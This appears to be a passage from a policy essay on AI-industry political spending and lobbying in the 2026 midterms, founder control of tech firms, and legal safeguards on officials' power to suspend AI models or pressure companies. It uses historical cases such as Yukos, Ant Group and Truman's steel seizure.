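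*Citizens United* left limits on contributions to candidates in place and upheld disclosure rules. A law requiring super PACs and political nonprofits to name their original donors would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge if Congress drafted it narrowly.

### Montana and Hawaii try corporate law

Hawaii and Montana are trying to get around *Citizens United* by changing the powers they give companies. Under the theory described in KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics*, a company has only the powers a state gives it, so a state can decline to give it the power to spend on elections. Hawaii adopted such a law in May 2026. Montana's voters approved one in November with about 65% of the vote, according to Thomas (2026), in *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*.

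Montana's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers unions and nonprofits as well as companies, including those based in other states. Holtzman Vogel says a violator would forfeit privileges such as limited liability, which protects shareholders from the company's debts. Montana would thus treat a company's legal form as something the state grants and can revoke.

Opponents sued in federal court within 48 hours of Montana's vote, according to Between The Lines' *Montana Voters Back Bold New Challenge*. Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026) reports that two suits against Hawaii's law were awaiting rulings in mid-November. Both laws will probably fail in court, because *Citizens United* rejected the argument that a state may require corporations to give up political speech in return for corporate privileges, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate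 election spending.

UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending* points out that even if Montana won, Elon Musk could still spend his own money there, although Tesla and SpaceX could not. This is a serious gap for AI, because individuals provided much of the industry's political money in 2026.

### The right to be heard

Companies also have good reasons to take part in politics. Laws affect their owners, employees and customers, and companies often know things that legislators don't. The chamber of commerce in Kalispell, Montana, worried that it could no longer campaign on local issues. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of nonprofits and trade associations. The American Civil Liberties Union, which has no stake in corporate profits, also told the court that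 Hawaii's law violates the First Amendment.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthens this argument. A company that could not criticise officials in public would have had to choose between obeying them and suing. A ban on company political spending would also stop Anthropic from supporting candidates who want stricter rules for AI.

Limits on election spending could stop a company from spending $25 million on advertisements about a candidate, but it could still testify, publish research, answer consultations and criticise a minister. However, American courts treat such advertisements as protected speech too, and a government that could restrict them might use that power against its critics.

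### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks led the spending on AI policy. Leading the Future favors light federal rules that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Public First supports stricter oversight. Its political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta also set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

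NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won.

| Candidate and race | Money from the two networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York House primary | $15 million for, about $8 million against | Lost |
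| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | $4.1–5.2 million for, by different counts | Lost |
| Byron Donalds, Florida governor | More than $2 million for | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina House primary | More than $1.6 million for | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Illinois House primary | $1.4 million for | Lost |

Other technology interests spent much more. Fairshake, the crypto industry's committee, spent $166 million, and Musk spent more than $445 million. About $224 million of Musk's money supported Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*.

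Industry donors also gave much smaller amounts directly to candidates. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who is due to replace him. Giving both men nearly the same amount is a sensible way to stay on good terms with whoever wins, but the donations do not show that either man did anything in return.

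### Whether the money changes votes

The two networks' win rates are a poor measure of their influence, because a group can improve its record by backing people who would have won anyway. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections.

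Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so his defeat doesn't simply prove that the money against him worked, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned. The defeat still looks like the clearest success for the industry, since Bores wrote New York's AI law and was the industry's first major target.

Experiments suggest that such money matters more in primaries. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer, so an advertisement has more chance of changing someone's mind in a primary, where all the candidates belong to one party. That may be why Leading the Future concentrated on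 primaries, a focus reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Public opinion can also outweigh political spending. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and the local votes on data centres went against the industry even though it was far richer than its opponents. Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

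### Whether it changes laws

A donor might gain influence over legislation even if advertisements win few elections. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of them, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to have the opposite effect from the one expected. But these studies don't cover bills that never reach a vote or details that lobbyists change in committee.

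Donating does seem to help people get meetings with officials. In a 2016 experiment, Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the request described the attendees as donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part as when it described them as constituents. A meeting lets a company explain its case, a chance other citizens may not get, though it doesn't guarantee a vote.

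However, donors cannot count on the loyalty of the candidates they support. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Blocking a law is easier than passing one, since a bill needs both houses of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. An industry that wants no new rules therefore needs fewer allies than its opponents do. Legislators may also avoid a subject because they fear becoming the next target of industry spending, and spending records would not show this. After the 2026 results, they may fear angry voters more than industry spending. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, makes this argument in the story NDTV Profit carried, though the progressive group that employs him has an interest in making it.

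### Moving between companies and government

A company can also gain influence through the people it hires and those it lends to government. Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government in a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled in office. Senior officials must normally wait a year before lobbying their old department. Former House members must wait one year before lobbying Congress, and former senators must wait two. But all of them can join a company immediately and advise its lobbyists behind the scenes.

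In a 2012 study, Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. Their general knowledge of politics had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator.

Officials must also stay out of decisions that affect their own finances, but the government can waive this rule. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's chief AI adviser. Part-time "special government employees", such as Musk while at the Department of Government Efficiency, can keep their private jobs. Also in 2025, the Army made senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time officers in its reserve.

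Governments need people from AI companies because few career officials have trained a frontier model. Very long bans would keep many of them away. A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring officials to sell their AI shares, requiring every waiver to be published with reasons, and extending the waiting period to cover behind-the-scenes advice. Conditions on people who choose public office would probably survive a court challenge, but restrictions after they leave are less likely to, because lobbying is protected speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against Missouri's two-year lobbying ban for former legislators.

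### Founders who cannot be outvoted

At some companies, one person decides how to use this influence. A company can give its founder shares with ten votes each and everybody else shares with one vote each. A founder with 13% of the shares then has 60% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has more than 60% of the votes at Meta, according to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025). Other shareholders cannot remove him or stop Meta from funding a super PAC, and nobody inside the company can take away his power. Regulators and courts can still penalise Meta.

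Shareholders can sometimes sue instead, but states have made that harder. Renta, who works for a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reports that Delaware weakened its rules on insiders' conflicts of interest in 2025 after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to incorporate their companies elsewhere. Texas now lets companies block suits by all but very large shareholders. A company can change its legal home without building new offices or data centres, so a threat to do that is much more credible than a threat to move the business. Delaware is also vulnerable to such threats because incorporation fees pay for a large part of its budget.

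Congress could set a national rule that no state could undercut. For example, it could require extra votes to expire after seven years unless the other shareholders agreed to keep them. For about sixty years, until the 1980s, the New York Stock Exchange generally refused to list companies with unequal voting shares. The SEC tried to restrict these shares in 1988, but a court ruled two years later that it had no authority to do so. Congress does have that authority, and used it for utilities in the 1935 Act, which let the SEC correct an unfair distribution of votes among a utility's shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1946.

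Giving every share an equal vote would make a founder answer to investors rather than to the public. Many investors would vote for more political spending if it raised profits.

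## Limits on the officials who hold the power to withdraw

An official who can suspend a model, refuse chips or cancel a contract can use that power to punish a critic or protect a friend. A developer or compute owner can therefore obey the official without being accountable to public authority.

Accountability depends on legal duties and an independent court to settle disputes about them. Those duties stay the same when a new president takes office, and a company can meet them while openly opposing the government. When President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in 1952, the owners obeyed under protest, kept the mills running and sued. A company that does what the president wants may be giving in to an unlawful demand, or doing favours so that officials will excuse it from rules that bind its competitors.

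### How Russia broke Yukos

In 2003 the Russian oil company Yukos had around 100,000 employees and a market value of more than $33 billion, according to the case summary *Yukos Universal Limited (Isle of Man) v The Russian Federation*. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, supported opposition parties. The authorities arrested him that year and later sent the company a tax bill of about $27 billion. In December 2004 they auctioned its main production unit for about half what two banks had estimated it was worth, according to International Arbitration Attorney. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and the state companies Rosneft and Gazprom acquired its remaining assets.

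According to IISD's *Yukos v. Russia*, an international tribunal found in 2014 that the Russian courts hearing the cases against Yukos had "bent to the will of Russian executive authorities". Each step against the company had a legal form, and its owners had abused Russia's low-tax regions, but the tribunal concluded that Russia would have tried to bankrupt Yukos even if it had paid the taxes. Companies that expect to be punished even if they obey have less reason to obey.

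The tribunal awarded the main shareholders $50 billion, after deducting a quarter for their misconduct. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the award in October 2025, 22 years after Khodorkovsky's arrest. Even if Russia paid, the money would compensate the shareholders but would not restore the company.

The Russian state gained control over much of the oil industry. Big business also became obedient to the state because it lost any ability to act independently, according to OSW's *The "Yukos Affair", its Motives and Implications*.

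The economic cost is harder to measure. The NZ Herald reported that about $7.8 billion of capital left Russia in 2004 and that oil drilling fell. According to The Washington Times (2005), the World Bank blamed low investment in oil on higher taxes and on uncertainty after the state took Yukos's main unit. Russia's finance minister, Alexei Kudrin, said he saw no significant effect from Yukos and pointed to a small banking crisis (quoted in The Independent's *Russia sees $12bn drain on capital in the pipeline*). By August 2005 the stock market was soaring and foreign investment was growing, although Russians were moving their money abroad faster, according to RFE/RL (2005).

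Russia Matters' *Khodorkovsky Marks the Spot* reports a longer decline, with net foreign investment falling from 2.6% of GDP in 2004 to 0.5% in 2018. But the decline began only after 2008, so the financial crisis and the sanctions over Crimea probably explain much of it. The evidence is better for an early loss of investment in the oil industry than for lasting damage to the whole economy.

### How China stopped Ant Group's share sale

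Ant Group, a Chinese payments and lending company that Jack Ma controlled, planned to start trading on the stock market on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, a world record, in a sale that valued the company at more than $300 billion. On 24 October Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange halted the sale the next day. The Wall Street Journal later reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt it.

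The regulators had reason for concern, because Ant arranged a huge number of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, leaving banks with nearly all the risk. Draft rules published three days before Ant's planned stock market debut would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of such joint loans. But the regulators had already approved the share sale, and no independent court examined why they changed their minds after Ma's speech.

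The crackdown spread to other technology companies and to private tutoring. Ant had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and Ma gave up control in 2023. The state could supervise a risky lender more closely, and business leaders became much more careful about criticising officials.

When Ant offered to buy back shares in July 2023, it valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less than in 2020. Shares in its affiliate Alibaba lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Some of Ant's loss came from sensible rules that made its lending less profitable, and pandemic lockdowns and new competitors also hurt Alibaba. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, and encouraged them to invest, evidently because the government thought it had frightened private business too much.

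### How the Supreme Court stopped Truman

A few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin on 9 April 1952, Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over the mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and he believed a stoppage would endanger them. He reported the order to Congress the next morning and got no response.

The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June by six votes to three. In the majority opinion, published by FindLaw, Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle the president to take over factories at home to settle a labour dispute. The government called the seizure procedure available under the Defense Production Act too cumbersome and slow,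 but the Court did not accept urgency as a substitute for legal authority.

Lawyers now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on the majority opinion. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done. A president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. If Congress has been silent, the president's authority is uncertain and may depend on events.

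This makes existing statutes very important for AI. The Commerce Department cited export laws when it ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, so a court would have had to decide whether those laws covered remote use. A president who sent troops to switch off a data centre without citing any statute would have a much weaker case, and it would be weaker still if Congress had passed something like the FRONTIER Act, which would forbid officials from restricting models over imminent catastrophic risk except through its own procedure.

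Jackson also suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend individual rights in a crisis, and governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler made the suspension permanent. Britain gave its ministers great power in both world wars, but Parliament could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

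The steel owners still waited 55 days. A district court ruled for them on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided. An AI developer could lose its technical lead in that time. The controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days without a court ruling. The precedent also limits only presidents who act without Congress, so it would not protect a company against a badly written statute that gave officials too much power.

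### What each safeguard prevents, and how much time it costs

A statute can list the dangers that justify suspending a model, so that officials cannot invent a reason afterwards and companies know in advance what could lose them their permission to operate. The list causes no delay in an emergency because legislators have already written it. But a new kind of danger may fall outside the list, and amending a law can take months. The list also needs honest courts to apply it, because officials can misuse even ordinary laws, as Russia did when it used tax law against the oil company Yukos.

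Notice and a hearing let a company correct mistakes and fix faults before it loses anything. Before a US federal agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must describe the problem in writing and give the holder a chance to show that it complies, or to start complying, under section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code (reproduced on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page). ATF, the federal agency that licenses explosives dealers, gives them 15 days to respond, according to its *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance*.

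An agency can skip this step if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. "Public interest" is broad enough to cover almost anything, so an AI law should define the exception more narrowly. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from section 558, so Anthropic could not have relied on that section in June.

Section 558(c) also keeps a licence in force past its expiry date until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applied in time. This protects companies from slow officials, but it also removes the kind of leverage that expiry dates gave Parliament over the East India Company. If Congress wanted a regulator to have that leverage over AI developers, it would have to write a different rule for their charters.

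Published written reasons let other companies, journalists and legislators check whether officials treat similar models alike. They also make it harder for officials to change their explanation later. Writing them might take a day or two, and officials would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, though a judge could still read those details in private.

Without prompt court review, an official could keep using a legally doubtful power until the model is out of date and the dispute no longer matters. Courts took about six months to rule on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, although they can issue temporary orders within days. If a judge must approve a suspension before it starts, even a short delay could let a dangerous model spread. Reviewing the suspension afterwards avoids that delay, but customers lose the service while they wait for a ruling. A judge who must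 decide within a week will also need independent technical advice, or will tend to trust whichever side sounds more expert.

An expiry date prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. It doesn't slow the first order, but officials must spend time justifying each renewal, and a dangerous model could return if someone misses a deadline.

When one body grants approvals and another can withdraw them, it is harder for one official to trade approvals for favours. The separation also helps when an approval was a mistake, because the people who granted it may not want to admit the error. Until 2010 a single US agency sold offshore drilling leases, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government gave leasing and safety enforcement to separate agencies. However, two bodies may need to examine the same evidence, and each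 may wait for the other to act.

Legislative override lets elected representatives end a suspension order that a regulator and a court have both allowed. This is difficult in the United States because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress voted in 2019 to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. A statute can avoid this problem by making long suspensions expire unless Congress votes to continue them. This safeguard suits only long suspensions because legislatures are too slow to supervise the first few weeks. Members might also vote to help a donor.

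### A 30-day suspension, day by day

Suppose a regulator discovers that a model on public sale will help almost anyone attack hospital computer systems, and the developer refuses to withdraw it. The invented timetable below shows how a law could combine the safeguards.

| Day | Who must act | What they must do | If they do not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Regulator | Issue an order naming the statutory ground, and send the evidence to the developer and a court | The model stays on sale |
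| 2 | Regulator | Publish its reasons, without details that would help attackers | The order ends |
| 7 | Judge | Confirm that the evidence supports the stated ground | The order ends |
| 12 | Developer | Answer the evidence or submit a repair | The order continues |
| 20 | Regulator | Test any repair, and ask a separate panel for an extension if danger remains | The order ends on day 30 |
| 27 | Panel | Hear both sides and approve the extension in writing | The order ends on day 30 |
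| 30 | Judge | Confirm the extension | The order ends at midnight |

The model goes off the market on day 0, so none of these safeguards delays the first response. On day 12 the developer submits a filter that blocks the attacks. If the filter works, the regulator lifts the order. If it fails, the regulator applies for another 30 days, and the model stays off the market on day 31 only if both the panel and the judge agree. The developer can't delay the process by staying silent, because extending the order requires action only from officials and judges.

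The suspension would end after 90 days in total unless the legislature voted to continue it. That would allow time to hold hearings, or to amend the law if the danger was permanent.

The timetable is stricter on officials than the FRONTIER Act's, under which a provisional order could last up to 45 days before a court heard an ordinary challenge. The main risk is that the order might end through incompetence, or because a judge fell ill on day 7, and a dangerous model could go back on sale. The law could reduce this risk by naming a substitute judge and allowing one 48-hour extension.

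### The president and Nvidia's board

All these safeguards apply to formal orders, but a president may be able to get results without issuing one. Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November 2026 and announced it the next day. On 17 November the board's chairman said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to a company filing described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

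In between, President Trump argued for Huang's return at a press conference and sent senior administration officials to persuade the board, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). Vice President JD Vance was among those who pressed the directors. Semafor reported that Trump phoned into a board meeting. Trump said afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*.

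A president has no legal vote on who runs Nvidia, but Trump's administration decides which chips the company may export. Trump also said in 2025 that he had once considered breaking it up, according to *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025). Even without a threat, Nvidia's directors knew what the government could do to the company.

Nvidia said that input from senior officials made it confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Federal investigations were still under way. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) notes that the company did not identify the officials. Shareholders therefore cannot tell whether the directors received a careful assessment or only the president's preference.

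The directors also had a commercial reason to change their minds. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, according to Lau and colleagues, and its shares closed up more than 31% on the day it announced his return (Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School thought the falling share price and Trump's support for Huang had both put substantial pressure on the board. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

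Personal ties had already helped Nvidia. The administration reversed a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025, soon after Huang met Trump, and in December agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 after months of lobbying by Huang. Such ties can give a company influence over the president, as well as giving the president influence over the company. According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he did not believe Trump had expected anything in return for the reinstatement.

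Trump also had a possible financial interest. Disclosures show that he bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia stock earlier in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Trump Scrambles to Control Nvidia Leadership as Scandal Balloons*. The criminal conflict-of-interest law that binds other officials does not cover the president.

A court would have had no order to review in this case. Congress can investigate, and Democratic leaders have promised to do so when they take control in January. Congress could also require officials to record and publish their contacts with the boards of companies they regulate, and require a board that relies on government assurances to disclose who gave them. These rules would let the public learn about a phone call without waiting for a leak, though they would not prevent the call.

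### Public consent and the division of powers

An official can follow every procedure and still lack public support. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is used rightfully. Even if a model is safe and useful, people may still ask who authorised the rules. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, gives reasoned decisions about what users may post, but it cannot explain why Meta should have so much control over public speech.

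Abiri therefore wants AI rules to come from institutions that people already accept as authoritative, with reasons they can understand and a real chance to challenge decisions. The federal review of frontier models does badly by this standard because the government has kept its framework secret. But public acceptance cannot replace legal limits. Many Russians disliked the tycoons who had bought state companies cheaply in the 1990s, so an attack on one of them could be popular even if it was unlawful.

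*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending the separation of powers beyond government. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, and proposes that each check the others. Spreading power this way would make it harder for a president and a developer to act together without opposition. The paper does not claim that AI is a person, but calling an AI system an actor could still blur responsibility. A court can fine a company or remove its directors, but it cannot usefully punish a model.

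### Whether to fear companies or the state more

People who fear company power point out that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI developer. They worry that a rich company will use every hearing and appeal to delay regulators while the company becomes harder to replace. The government's failure to cut most of SpaceX's contracts in 2025 supports this worry. They also argue that slow procedures suited industries whose products changed less quickly.

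Those who fear state power reply that a company cannot arrest its critics. Russia imprisoned Mikhail Khodorkovsky for ten years even though he was one of the richest people in the country. A government that controlled frontier AI could also use it for surveillance, or for the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. On this view, having several private developers is a useful check on the state, even if none of them is especially public-spirited.

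Much of the disagreement depends on whether courts are independent and whether the executive obeys them. Truman returned the steel mills after losing in court, so it was less dangerous to give considerable power to the American state of 1952 than to Russia in 2003. But a country's courts can weaken over time, and a law written for a restrained president will still be available to a successor who may not be. The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI companies could become too powerful to regulate, and the history of older industries can't settle that.

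Fear of company power is a good reason to let regulators act on the first day, but not to exempt them from review. The timetable above allows an immediate suspension, and the developer cannot prolong the process. People who fear the state more than companies should find a power to suspend models easier to accept than nationalisation, because it lets officials stop others from using a model without letting them use it themselves.
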